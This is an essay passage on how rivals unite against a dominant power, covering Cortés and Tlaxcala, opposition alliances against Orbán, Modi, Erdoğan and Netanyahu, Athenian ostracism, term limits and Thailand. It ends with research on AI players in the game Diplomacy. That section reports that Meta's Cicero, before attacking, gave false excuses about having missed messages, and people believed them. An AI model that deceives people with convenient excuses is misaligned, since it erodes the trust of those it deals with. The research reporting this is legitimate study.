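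Cortés had reason to present events as the result of his own planning, because he had set out against the orders of the governor of Cuba and needed to impress the king. For a long time historians largely accepted his account.

Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall put much more weight on the aims of the local powers, above all Tlaxcala, an independent state that the empire had surrounded and fought for decades. When Tlaxcala's army attacked the Spaniards in September 1519 and could not destroy them, its leaders decided to use them. Spanish guns, horses and steel swords could break an enemy line, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could then attack through the gap. The first joint target was Cholula, which had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the empire. The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred many of its people, and Hassig argues that the attack served Tlaxcala's interests at least as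 well as Cortés's.

In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out and killed most of them. The survivors, many of them wounded, retreated to Tlaxcala. Envoys from Tenochtitlan offered Tlaxcala peace, and Xicotencatl the Younger, a Tlaxcalan commander, wanted to accept. The Tlaxcalans could have ended the expedition within a day. Most of their leaders chose to keep fighting alongside the Spaniards, and Tlaxcalans later testified that they had demanded terms in return, including freedom from tribute, a share of the loot and control of several neighbouring towns.

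Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor. A dispute over the throne split Texcoco, the empire's second city, and one claimant joined the Spaniards. Other towns around the lake changed sides as the siege went on, presumably because they could see who was likely to win.

In 1521 the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think they had used the Spaniards successfully, since their old enemy was defeated and there were still few Spaniards. Their position worsened over the following decades as more Spaniards arrived and epidemics killed most of the native population. Tlaxcala kept its own government and won some privileges from the Spanish crown, but it ended up paying tribute too. Many of the Spaniards' other allies got less. Camilla Townsend, who gives more weight than Restall to Spanish technology, stresses that Cortés had behind him a society that could keep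 sending ships. Anyone who judged his strength only by the soldiers he had with him was therefore bound to underestimate it.

Cortés was an opportunist with a talent for playing people off against each other, but the divisions he exploited existed before he arrived. Tlaxcala already wanted an ally against Tenochtitlan. The case is better evidence that an outsider can exploit a divided region than that a skilled leader can divide one.

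### Restraint and good reasons

Tlaxcala's only way to hold the Spaniards to their promises was to petition the Spanish king. G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can gain by giving weaker partners better protection than this. After a great war, the winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build an order they will accept. The last option requires what he calls strategic restraint. The winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power and give the others a say, and in return they agree to stay in the order after the winner weakens. This arrangement addresses the commitment problem that kept the strongest players in Wuhan out of so many coalitions.

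The exchange can be very profitable. Suppose a leader could take 70 units a year but would face a 20 percent chance each year of being overthrown. On average it would last five years and collect 350 units. If taking only 55 a year reduced the risk to 5 percent, it would last 20 years on average and collect 1,100. (The figures are invented, and restraint would be a bad idea if it hardly affected the risk.)

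Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and finds that the victors relied on institutions more over time, and most successfully after 1945. He thinks democracies are better at this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. His best example is NATO, which kept American troops in Europe, reassuring the Europeans that the United States wouldn't leave, and gave them regular opportunities to influence American policy.

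Critics such as Schweller reply that institutions can't restrain a state that is strong enough to ignore them. The United States has a veto in the UN Security Council, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval. Western Europe also feared the Soviet army, so it might have accepted American leadership on much worse terms. Both points are fair, but a limit the leader can break is still useful if breaking it is public and does the leader some harm, because partners at least get a warning.

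Stacie Goddard argues in *When Right Makes Might* (2018) that how other states interpret a leader's actions depends partly on how the leader justifies them. A rising state is more likely to escape resistance if it appeals to principles that the other powers share, and if its words can mean different things to different audiences. In 1864 Prussia attacked Denmark over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Its minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, told the other powers that he was defending a treaty Denmark had broken, which made him sound like a conservative. He also appealed to German nationalists, who wanted to free the duchies from Danish rule. Austria fought alongside Prussia, and no other state intervened. Within seven years Prussia had defeated Austria and France and united Germany.

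Britain could do little to fight Prussia on land in 1864, Russia was grateful for Prussian help against a Polish revolt, and France had an army in Mexico. These facts may explain most of what happened. Goddard would reply that the powers could have responded in several ways, and that Bismarck's arguments made it harder for his opponents to win support for acting.

Her account of the 1930s is more persuasive. Hitler justified his moves into the Rhineland, Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia by appealing to equality among nations and self-determination, principles that the victors of 1918 had proclaimed. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, where the population was Czech and neither argument applied, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland. Even here, the effects of his words and his actions are hard to separate, because the occupation both ruined his justification and gave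 Britain direct evidence that he wanted more than German-speaking territory.

The theory suggests that a leader who keeps winning should justify each victory by a rule that rivals also believe in. That rule then limits what the leader can take next. For example, a leader who has justified ten gains by self-determination will have trouble explaining one that violates it.

### What division costs

The most obvious limit is money. In the example with 101 voters, the leader must pay 1.98 units at every vote to be safe, while the rival only needs to have 1 unit available and doesn't have to spend it. After ten votes the leader has spent nearly 20 units and the rival nothing. The leader can afford this if each victory brings in more than it costs, as conquest did for Qin, but a politician who wins votes on matters of principle has no such income.

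Concessions also have to be acceptable at home. Wallsh and colleagues expect that the United States could eventually split China and Russia only by accommodating one of them, but in 2022 they saw little room to do so.

Promises to different partners can conflict. Napoleon had given Prussia Hanover to keep it out of the war of 1805. While negotiating with Britain in the summer of 1806, his government offered to return Hanover to the British king, who had previously ruled it. The Prussians found out and mobilised in August. They had other grievances, including Napoleon's new league of German states, but the discovery helped turn a neutral Prussia into an enemy. Napoleon easily won the war that followed, so the mistake did him little harm at first.

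The more partners a leader has, the more likely such a discovery becomes. Three partners form three pairs who might compare what they have heard, and ten form 45. A leader can reduce the danger by promising everyone the same thing, as it would when buying all 101 voters, but then it can't offer each partner what that partner values most.

Rewards can also strengthen a future opponent. The 1939 pact with the Soviet Union let Germany defeat France without fighting on a second front, but it gave the Soviets new territory and almost two years to arm. Germany attacked them in June 1941 and lost the war mainly in the east. Hitler had postponed the coalition against him, which also included the United States when it formed.

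The last difficulty is that each success makes the leader's next promise harder to believe, because partners can see what happened to earlier ones. By 1813 Austria had little reason to trust Napoleon's offers. A leader in his position has to give a partner something in advance that it can keep. Stalin didn't need to trust Hitler to accept eastern Poland, because the Soviet army occupied it.

Qin's record shows that a bad reputation can take a long time to matter. Qin cheated Chu in 313 BC and was still dividing its rivals 80 years later. Rulers who knew Qin could not be trusted could still prefer a few years of peace, or land from a weaker neighbour, to a war fought mostly for others' benefit. Some of their ministers were also taking Qin's money. Qi stayed out while Qin conquered the other five states between 230 and 222 BC. When Qin's army reached Qi the next year, Qi had no one left to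 ask for help and surrendered almost without a fight.

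## Opposition alliances, bans and other ways to stop a dominant politician

Parties that keep losing to the same politician have an easier task than the states that fought Qin, because they only have to stop competing with each other for votes, not raise armies. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of the vote and two opponents have 35 and 25. Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most votes wins, the leader wins even though 60 percent voted for someone else. If every district votes like this, the leader's party takes every seat.

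In 1992, Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi won re-election with 36 percent of the vote, while his three main opponents shared 63 percent. He beat a divided opposition again in 1997, with about 40 percent.

### Why the votes don't simply add up

If the two opponents in the example joined forces, they wouldn't necessarily get 60 percent, because some supporters of the smaller party may dislike the larger one even more than they dislike the leader. Suppose the smaller party withdraws and endorses the larger. Half of the smaller party's voters follow, 40 percent switch to the leader, and 10 percent stay at home. The alliance then has the support of 47.5 percent of the original voters, and the leader has 50 percent. The alliance wins only if the share of the smaller party's voters who follow exceeds the share who switch by more than 20 percentage points. An alliance of two similar parties should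 manage that easily, but one between socialists and nationalists might not.

An alliance can also attract people who supported neither party, because a vote against the leader no longer looks wasted. The previous election's results are therefore a poor guide to how an alliance will do.

| Alliance | Its parties' combined share at the previous election | The alliance's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2022 | 46% | 34% |
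| India, 1977 | about 26% | 41% |
| Cambodia, 2013 | 29% | 44% |

These changes had causes besides the alliances. The Hungarian election took place less than six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government, which dominated the media, accused the opposition of wanting to drag the country into the war. In India, voters were reacting to the 21 months in which Indira Gandhi had jailed opponents and censored the press. Voters' opinion of the government probably mattered more than whether its opponents had merged.

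The benefit of uniting also depends on the electoral system. Under proportional representation, two parties win about as many seats separately as together, unless one of them is too small to enter parliament. Israeli parties need 3.25 percent of the vote to enter. In 2022 Meretz and Balad, two parties opposed to Benjamin Netanyahu, narrowly missed that threshold, and his bloc won 64 of the 120 seats with 48.4 percent of the vote. In a run-off between the top two candidates, voters can unite even if the parties didn't in the first round.

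### What the cross-national studies found

Most of the research on opposition alliances concerns competitive authoritarian regimes, where elections are real but the government uses the state to tilt them in its favour. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) counted 33 such regimes in 1995. Their leaders often win because they control broadcasters, police and public money. They might not keep winning against opponents with equal resources, so the studies measure how well alliances work against entrenched power more than against skill.

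Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, examined 50 elections held between 1990 and 2002. Fifteen had a "liberalizing outcome", which often meant a new government that was less authoritarian than the old one. An opposition alliance was among the best predictors of such an outcome.

In *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, Donno (2013) covers the years from 1990 to 2007 and separates competitive regimes from hegemonic ones, where the ruling party faces no serious challenge. She argues that elections in competitive regimes are more likely to lead to democracy, but only if the government is under pressure from an opposition alliance or from foreign governments that attach conditions to benefits such as aid.

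In most of the elections studied, however, the opposition stays divided. This is partly because parties free ride and find it hard to judge how strong or reliable a possible partner is. Jennifer Gandhi and Ora John Reuter found that in legislative elections under dictatorships from 1946 to 2006, alliances were more common where the parties were stable. In a thesis on 97 elections in 42 countries, Atas found that popular protests made opposition parties more likely to coordinate in hegemonic regimes but not in competitive ones. Parties may learn more from protests where election results are a poor guide to how unpopular the government is.

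Michael Wahman found that opposition parties in these regimes form alliances more readily when they think they can win. If so, some alliances form because the government is already weak, much as Napoleon's enemies all united only after his disaster in Russia. This partly explains why alliances are associated with victory. Levitsky and Way also explain the fall of these governments largely without referring to alliances. In their account, regimes with close ties to the West became democratic, and elsewhere the outcome depended on how well organised the ruling party and the state were.

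An alliance that comes close to winning can leave its members worse off. *When you come at the king*, a comparison of opposition alliances across countries, finds that alliances generally do better at the polls. But when an opposition does exceptionally well and still fails to take power, repression tends to increase and later elections become less fair. The government now feels threatened, and it still controls the police and the courts. *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research from Stanford University's CDDRL, adds that levels of democracy fall sharply as the opposition's share of the vote approaches 50 percent. The link to repression and fraud is somewhat weaker, possibly because rulers have other methods, such as reducing the number of seats that opponents can contest.

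The research's main example is Cambodia, where two opposition parties merged in 2012 and won 55 of the 123 seats a year later. In November 2017, with another election approaching, the Supreme Court dissolved the merged party. The ruling party then won all 125 seats in 2018. An opposition that expects to do as well as Cambodia's did therefore has to consider how the government will respond.

### Alliances in four countries

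The table compares seven contests in which opponents tried to remove a dominant leader.

| Election | Main challenger | Challenger's seats | Leader's side | All seats | Did the leader lose office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1977 | Merged party | 295 | 154 | 542 | Yes |
| Israel, 2021 | Eight parties, allied after the election | 62 | 52 | 120 | Yes |
| Hungary, 2022 | Six-party list | 57 | 135 | 199 | No |
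| Turkey, 2023 | Six-party alliance | 212 | 323 | 600 | No |
| India, 2024 | More than two dozen parties | 234 | 293 | 543 | No |
| Hungary, April 2026 | One new party | 141 | 52 | 199 | Yes |
| Israel, October 2026 | Several parties, with Arab parties outside the bloc | 48, plus 19 | 53 | 120 | Undecided on 6 December |

India offers the clearest evidence that uniting can work, and also that it may not be enough. In 1971 several opposition parties formed an alliance against Indira Gandhi and lost badly. In 1977, after the Emergency, four parties merged into the Janata Party and beat her. Narendra Modi faced a larger alliance in 2024. His party's share of the vote fell by less than one percentage point, from 37.4 to 36.6, but it lost 63 of its 303 seats. Much of that loss came in Uttar Pradesh, the largest state, where the two main opposition parties had agreed not to run against each other.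 (His party also gained votes in the south, where they brought it few seats, so the national figures hide larger losses elsewhere.)

Modi stayed in office because he had allies too. Nitish Kumar, the chief minister of Bihar, hosted the opposition alliance's first meeting in June 2023 but changed sides the following January, and his party brought Modi 12 seats. Modi's alliance won 21 more seats than it needed for a majority, so it could have survived losing Kumar, but not losing both him and one other regional leader.

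The Turkish opposition alliance of 2023 shows how much trouble choosing a leader can cause. Its six parties included secular social democrats, nationalists and religious conservatives, and they took more than a year to agree on a presidential candidate. When most of them settled on Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who led the largest party, the nationalists' leader walked out because she thought other candidates had a better chance, but she returned three days later. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan led the first round by 49.5 to 44.9 percent and won the run-off by 52.2 to 47.8. Kılıçdaroğlu's party had also given four small partners places on its parliamentary lists, and their candidates took more than 30 of the seats it won.

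The alliance broke up after the defeat. Kılıçdaroğlu's party chose a new leader and came first in the March 2024 local elections without its former allies, which suggests that many voters had objected to the candidate or the alliance more than to the party. Inflation was also very high, and voters may have found it easier to punish Erdoğan in an election that could not remove him.

### One new party in Hungary

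In Hungary, a broad alliance and a single new challenger ran against Viktor Orbán within four years of each other, which allows the two approaches to be compared. For the 2022 election, six parties held primaries and agreed on one candidate in each of the 106 districts, but they won only 19. The alliance ranged from the left to Jobbik, a formerly far-right party, and many former Jobbik voters did not vote for the alliance.

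Péter Magyar broke with Orbán's camp in 2024 and built up a party called Tisza without joining the old opposition. Tisza won 30 percent of the vote in the European election that June. In April 2026 it took 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026), and ended Orbán's 16 years in power.

Magyar was a conservative, so people tired of Orbán could vote for him without supporting the politicians that Orbán's party, Fidesz, had attacked for years. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports record turnout and says that Tisza seems to have mobilised both inactive voters and people disillusioned with the existing opposition. An alliance of the old parties would probably not have won over those disillusioned people.

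But Tisza also got much of what an alliance would have given it. Most of the other opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, and the Socialists, who had governed for 12 years, urged support for the strongest challenger. Magyar did not have to promise them ministries or agree on a programme with them. They gave way because opinion polls and the 2024 result had already shown who the main challenger was. The six parties of 2022 had needed a primary to choose their challenger, and their supporters were less willing to accept the result.

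The electoral system, designed by Orbán's own party, gives extra seats to the largest party. This helped Orbán as long as his party came first, as in 2022, when it won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. In 2026 the system helped Tisza instead, which won 71 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote. By one estimate in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza would have won two-thirds of the seats even without the rule that compensates winners.

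The comparison is imperfect because other conditions had changed by 2026. Orbán had governed for four more years, the economy had been weak, and a scandal over a presidential pardon had damaged his party. One success is also weak evidence about new challengers in general, since most new parties fail and few people remember them. Muharrem İnce, for example, left Kılıçdaroğlu's party to found his own, ran for president in 2023 and withdrew three days before the vote. A new challenger is probably the better choice when voters distrust the existing opposition, provided that the older parties stand aside.

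### Eight parties against Netanyahu

Netanyahu has been Israel's prime minister for most of the time since 2009. Under the country's proportional representation, a new challenger can't replace him alone, so his opponents need a coalition after the election whether or not they form an alliance before it.

In June 2021, Benjamin Netanyahu's opponents in Israel formed a government without him. Their coalition had eight parties from the left, centre and right, including for the first time an independent Arab party, and held 62 of the Knesset's 120 seats. It was a minimal winning coalition in Riker's sense, because even the smallest party had four seats and the loss of any party would have ended the majority. The other parties made a large concession by letting Naftali Bennett, whose party had won seven seats, become prime minister. One member of his party refused to support the coalition, and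 the government took office by 60 votes to 59.

Within a year the government had lost its majority. Another member of Bennett's party left in April 2022 and later became a minister under Netanyahu. The government dissolved parliament that June, and Netanyahu won the election in November.

Netanyahu lost his majority again in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority* (2026) gives his bloc 53 seats, against 48 for the opposition bloc and 19 for two Arab parties. Drukman (2026), in *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*, explains that the bloc won more votes but fewer seats because turnout rose sharply, particularly among Arab citizens, and this time no major party on the other side fell below the electoral threshold.

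Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief with a new centrist party, led the opposition. He received the first chance to form a government after 67 lawmakers recommended him, according to Azulay (2026) in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*. The opposition bloc and the Arab parties together had the same number of lawmakers, so a majority against Netanyahu existed from the start, but its members had great difficulty governing together.

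Eisenkot lost or risked losing support with either potential partner. Bennett would not back a government that relied on the Joint Arab List. Six members of Bennett's faction then broke away to support Eisenkot, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026). Support from an ultra-Orthodox party could have made the Arab votes less important, but the talks with it concerned an exemption from military service that Eisenkot had promised to end. Ravid (2026) notes in *Israel's Eisenkot announces he's formed a government, vote expected this week* that several members of Eisenkot's own party might refuse to vote for such a deal.

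Netanyahu meanwhile offered a unity government. Eisenkot refused, complaining of "hollow slogans about unity" and a lack of specifics in a statement quoted in Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox, again rejects Netanyahu's hand* (2026). On 6 December Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, and a parliamentary vote was expected within days, according to Lubell and Scheer's *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu* (2026). If all 48 members of his bloc voted for the government and all 53 of Netanyahu's voted against, Eisenkot would need at least six votes from outside the two blocs, even if everyone else abstained.

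### How long the winners stayed together

Alliances that defeat dominant leaders have often been short-lived. The Janata government lasted 28 months. Its leaders quarrelled over who should be prime minister, and Indira Gandhi encouraged the split by offering to support one of them, Charan Singh. She withdrew that support before he faced a vote in parliament. In January 1980 her party won 353 seats against two rival Janata parties.

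Kenya's opposition finally united in 2002 and won the presidency with 62 percent of the vote. Its two main leaders, Mwai Kibaki and Raila Odinga, had signed a private agreement under which Odinga expected to become prime minister. Kibaki did not honour it once he was president, and by 2005 the two were on opposite sides. In Malaysia, an opposition alliance defeated the coalition that had governed since independence in 1957, but the alliance collapsed in 2020 after 22 months in power. Its leader, Mahathir Mohamad, had promised to hand over power to Anwar Ibrahim but would not set a date.

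Riker thought coalitions break up after a total victory because nobody is left to exploit or fear. That doesn't explain India or Israel, where the defeated leader stayed in politics and was obviously trying to return. The danger of that return did not hold the winners together, partly because the defeated leader could recruit some of them. In Kenya and Malaysia, the partners had a commitment problem because only the person who took the top office could keep the promise to share it or give it up.

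These are well-known cases, and collapses are easier to remember than governments that served a full term. Still, a dominant politician who loses to a broad alliance has a reasonable chance of coming back. Magyar has an advantage because his own party holds more than two-thirds of the seats, so no partner can bring him down by leaving.

### Laughing at the best hunter

The members of an electoral alliance have to agree on a candidate. Turkey's opposition parties agreed for years that Erdoğan should go, but their alliance nearly broke up over who should replace him. Other methods require people to agree only on whom they don't want in charge.

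The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that many small societies without chiefs are equal because their members keep them that way. People too weak to resist a bully alone act together to dominate him, which Boehm called a "reverse dominance hierarchy". They may begin with gossip and ridicule. If he keeps giving orders, they ignore him or move away without him, and in extreme cases they kill him.

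The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of southern Africa made fun of a good hunter's kill, however large it was. One man told him that a young hunter who killed a lot of meat would come to think of himself as a chief, so they called his meat worthless to cool his heart. This is a rare description of a group responding to a person's repeated success before he has tried to use it to gain power.

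Boehm's survey covered 48 societies, including herders and small farmers as well as foragers. He looked for societies where ethnographers had described people deliberately restraining their leaders, so his count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is. The reports also vary widely in quality. Critics add that equality among mobile foragers may have simpler causes. As James Woodburn emphasised in the 1980s, these foragers store little, own little and can move away from people they don't get along with. Foragers on the northwest coast of North America, who could store large amounts of salmon, had chiefs and slaves. In many of the societies that anthropologists call egalitarian, men had more say than women.

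The evidence does show that people can restrain a would-be ruler without courts or written rules. Groups of a few dozen people who see each other daily have less trouble with free riding and secrecy than parties or states do. They also seem to object mainly to boasting and giving orders, so a successful hunter can keep hunting, and everyone shares the meat.

### Ostracism

The Athenians turned this kind of collective action into a formal procedure. Once a year, the assembly voted without debate on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens gathered in the marketplace about two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with a name scratched on it. The man named most often had ten days to leave Athens and could not return for ten years. He kept his property and his citizenship, and nobody had to accuse him of a crime.

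An ostracism vote counted only if enough people took part. Ancient writers disagree about whether it required 6,000 votes in total or 6,000 against one man, but most historians prefer the total. Six thousand was a large share of the citizens, though perhaps a fifth or less in most periods, and the requirement kept a small faction from using the procedure when few others voted. If the total is right, a man could be exiled with far fewer than half the votes against him, provided his enemies all named him while his friends split their votes among several others.

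The first ostracism took place in 487 BC and the last around 416. Historians can name about a dozen victims, though some are doubtful. According to a treatise from Aristotle's school, the first were friends of the family that had once ruled Athens as tyrants, and after that the Athenians removed anyone who seemed too powerful. The victims included Themistocles, who was most responsible for the naval victory over Persia in 480 BC, and Cimon, the most successful general of the next generation. Both cases fit the idea that success itself provokes resistance. But each man had also recently lost an argument over policy, in Cimon's case over helping Sparta, which probably made him easier to remove than he had been a few years earlier.

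Archaeologists have found more than 10,000 of the potsherds. One well near the Acropolis held 190 with Themistocles' name on them, written by only about 14 people. His opponents had apparently organised in advance and prepared them to hand out to voters.

A dominant politician could use ostracism too. Pericles's main rival, Thucydides the son of Melesias (not the historian), was ostracised around 443 BC, and Pericles then won election as general nearly every year until he died in 429. The last ostracism removed neither of the city's two leading politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades. As Plutarch tells it, both were in danger, so they combined their supporters against a third man, Hyperbolus, who had hoped to see one of them expelled. Historians doubt parts of Plutarch's story, but it shows a real weakness of ostracism, which is that the politician most skilled at building coalitions is also the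 one best able to organise the vote.

### Term limits

A term limit removes every winner after a fixed time, however popular, without anyone having to organise a vote against a particular person. The United States adopted its presidential term limit after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections in a row. His Republican opponents won control of Congress in 1946, and every Republican who voted on the amendment the next year supported it. They had lost to Roosevelt all four times, and he was dead by then, so they limited how long future presidents could serve.

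The Kenyan opposition won in 2002 partly because of a constitutional term limit. Moi could not run again, so the united opposition faced an inexperienced successor whom he had chosen. Several members of his government had wanted the nomination themselves and joined the opposition.

Leaders often try to escape term limits. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) studied 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000 and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay. Most sought a constitutional amendment, though some found a court to reinterpret the rules or put a loyal substitute in office, as Vladimir Putin did in 2008. When attempts failed, the cause was usually widespread public opposition and seldom a court ruling. A term limit therefore still depends on people willing to act together, but it helps them by giving everyone the same date and a clear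 rule to defend, so they don't have to agree on how many victories are too many.

### The parties that kept winning in Thailand

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, won his first Thai election in 2001 with a programme of cheap health care and rural credit. He had more money than his rivals, but his parties kept winning after he lost office and went into exile.

| Election | Party | Seats | What happened next |
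|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Thai Rak Thai | 248 of 500 | Thaksin served a full term |
| 2005 | Thai Rak Thai | about 375 of 500 | The army seized power in 2006, and a court dissolved the party in 2007 |
| 2007 | People's Power | 233 of 480 | Courts removed a prime minister and then dissolved the party, both in 2008 |
| 2011 | Pheu Thai | 265 of 500 | A court removed Thaksin's sister as prime minister in May 2014, and the army took over two weeks later |
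| 2019 | Pheu Thai | 136 of 500 | It came first, but senators chosen by the army helped keep the coup leader in office |
| 2023 | Pheu Thai | 141 of 500 | It came second and governed with parties close to the army |

The main party opposed to Thaksin, the Democrats, had not come first in an election since 1992. They boycotted the elections of 2006 and 2014, and courts annulled both. They entered government once, in December 2008, after the court had dissolved Thaksin's second party. The ban led one of that party's factions to change sides and help elect the Democrats' leader as prime minister, which gave the Democrats a majority they had been unable to win in elections.

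The grounds for removal were sometimes slight. In September 2008 the Constitutional Court dismissed a prime minister because he had accepted payment for hosting a television cooking show. Other cases were more serious, including one of electoral fraud by a senior party official. Thaksin's critics also had real complaints about his government, which had pressured the press and waged a drug war in which more than 2,000 people died. But the same courts and generals acted against one winner after another, so the facts of each case probably don't fully explain the removals.

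The bans largely failed to stop the political movement for almost two decades. Each time a court dissolved a party, most of its politicians moved to a new one and its voters followed. Cambodia's rulers succeeded faster because they also kept the banned party's leaders in jail or exile and did not let a strong successor party compete.

Court rulings had not stopped Thaksin's parties from winning elections, but in 2023 voters put a younger party, Move Forward, ahead of Pheu Thai. Move Forward wanted to reduce the army's power and reform the law against insulting the king, and the senators blocked its candidate for prime minister. Pheu Thai then left its alliance with Move Forward and formed a government with parties linked to the generals who had overthrown it. Thaksin returned from exile on the day parliament elected the new prime minister.

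The deal didn't protect him for long. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved Move Forward and, a week later, dismissed Pheu Thai's prime minister for appointing a minister with a criminal record. Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn took over, but the court removed her too in August 2025 because of a leaked phone call with Cambodia's former leader. Within two weeks parliament had elected Anutin Charnvirakul, from another party, as prime minister, and the Supreme Court had sent Thaksin to prison for a year.

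Winning elections gives a politician control only over what elections decide. In Thailand, elections did not decide who commanded the army, who sat on the Constitutional Court or, until 2024, who could vote in the Senate. Opponents who held those positions did not need a larger coalition of voters. A repeat winner who is good at finding partners can also try to win over judges and generals, which is roughly what Thaksin attempted in 2023. But he had little to offer them that they couldn't take back, and many of his own voters saw the bargain as a betrayal. His party, Pheu Thai, finished third in the February 2026 election.

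## AI players and AI advisers in coalition contests

Researchers can replay a board game as often as they like and put an AI in any seat, but they can't rerun a Thai election to see whether a better coalition builder would have kept the generals on his side. The game they have used most is Diplomacy, in which rivals can unite against a leader at any time.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. On each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. All units are equally strong, so an attacker normally needs a second unit's support to push a defender out, and that unit may belong to another player, whose promise of support is not binding.

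Diplomacy is a good test of balancing. Everyone can see who is ahead, and if one player has 12 centres, the others can have as many as 22 between them. But each of them would rather leave the fighting to someone else, and a weak player may do better by helping the leader in return for a centre or two. Stopping the leader is a realistic aim because a game can end without a winner, either when the survivors agree to a draw or when time runs out.

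In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI to play the full game at the level of strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planning program joined to a language model. The planner first predicts what every other player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

expected result − λ × (distance from usual human play),

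where a large λ means that the player mostly follows habit, and a small one means that the player mostly follows self-interest. The planner then picks Cicero's best orders, along with orders for a partner that the partner might plausibly accept. The language model, which Meta trained on about 40,000 online games with 12.9 million messages, writes a message to fit this plan. Filters throw out messages that make no sense or give too much away.

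The planner needed the term for human habits. An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself did badly among people, even in a version of the game where players couldn't talk, because it didn't behave as human allies expect.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8 percent on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

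Cicero won unusually often over the whole series, but its opponents had no chance to unite against this record. They couldn't see each other's usernames, so someone who had lost to Cicero one day could not recognise it the next. They also didn't know that an AI was playing, and only one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

Meta's researchers designed Cicero to be largely honest. In an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains that this was because a lie makes its victim less trusting in future, so a good player lies sparingly. When Cicero was about to attack someone, its filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plans, so it stopped writing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time. People frequently accepted this excuse and kept working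 with Cicero, unless they had already heard it from Cicero before.

Zijlstra also describes Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without talking. As Germany, it built fleets instead of armies and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't take the chance to attack, because they thought a Germany made up of fleets was no threat to them. They were wrong, and their mistake fits Walt's claim that people respond to threat more than to strength. However, this is one expert's recollection, and nobody counted how often players combined against Diplodocus once it was ahead.

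### People who knew about the AI

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games in which people knew from the start that an AI was playing, but not which powers it controlled. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

People learned to recognise Cicero as a game went on, and those who had met it before were better at it. They also treated it worse. They marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, and only 45 of their messages to each other. Since they wrote to Cicero more than twice as often, this comes to about 5 percent of the messages it received from people and 2 percent of the messages people received from one another. They suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, although an automatic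 check found that it broke its commitments less often than they did. (The check was unreliable, and about half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms.)

Distrust of this kind could be the beginning of a counter-coalition, but it didn't stop Cicero. One reason is that people held only two to four seats in each game, so they often had too few players to hold back the copies of Cicero even if they all cooperated. Another is that Cicero's advantage lay mostly in tactics. When a person had planned a different move, other people persuaded them to make the suggested one 21 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Cicero. In games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

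Cicero resembles a state with a better army more than a gifted coalition builder, so its victories are weak evidence about social skill. Talking may matter more in games between humans. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that in these games eventual winners used more negotiation tactics than losers at every stage, even among players with the same number of centres. This may be because good negotiators win more, or because a promising position makes other players keener to talk.

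### Language models against each other

Meta built Cicero specifically to play Diplomacy. Until recently, general-purpose language models were much worse at the game. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the tested models could finish even a minimal single-player version. Later that year, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got ordinary models to play complete games, partly by describing the board more clearly in text. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral, a small model, so there were no human players who might suspect that an opponent was an AI.

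After each round of negotiation, the players rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally. Relations usually got worse as a player's forces grew, which looks like balancing. But the paper's main text says that the other powers rated the growing player lower, while a caption says that the growing player rated the others lower. If the caption is right, the drop might only mean that leaders were planning to attack. Either way, the ratings don't show whether players acted against the leader, because a player can call the leader an enemy and still leave others to fight it.

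OpenAI's o3 stayed on unusually good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, but this may have held it back. Without negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a more aggressive model, by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. An actor that avoids opposition by keeping its allies happy may have to give up some of its gains.

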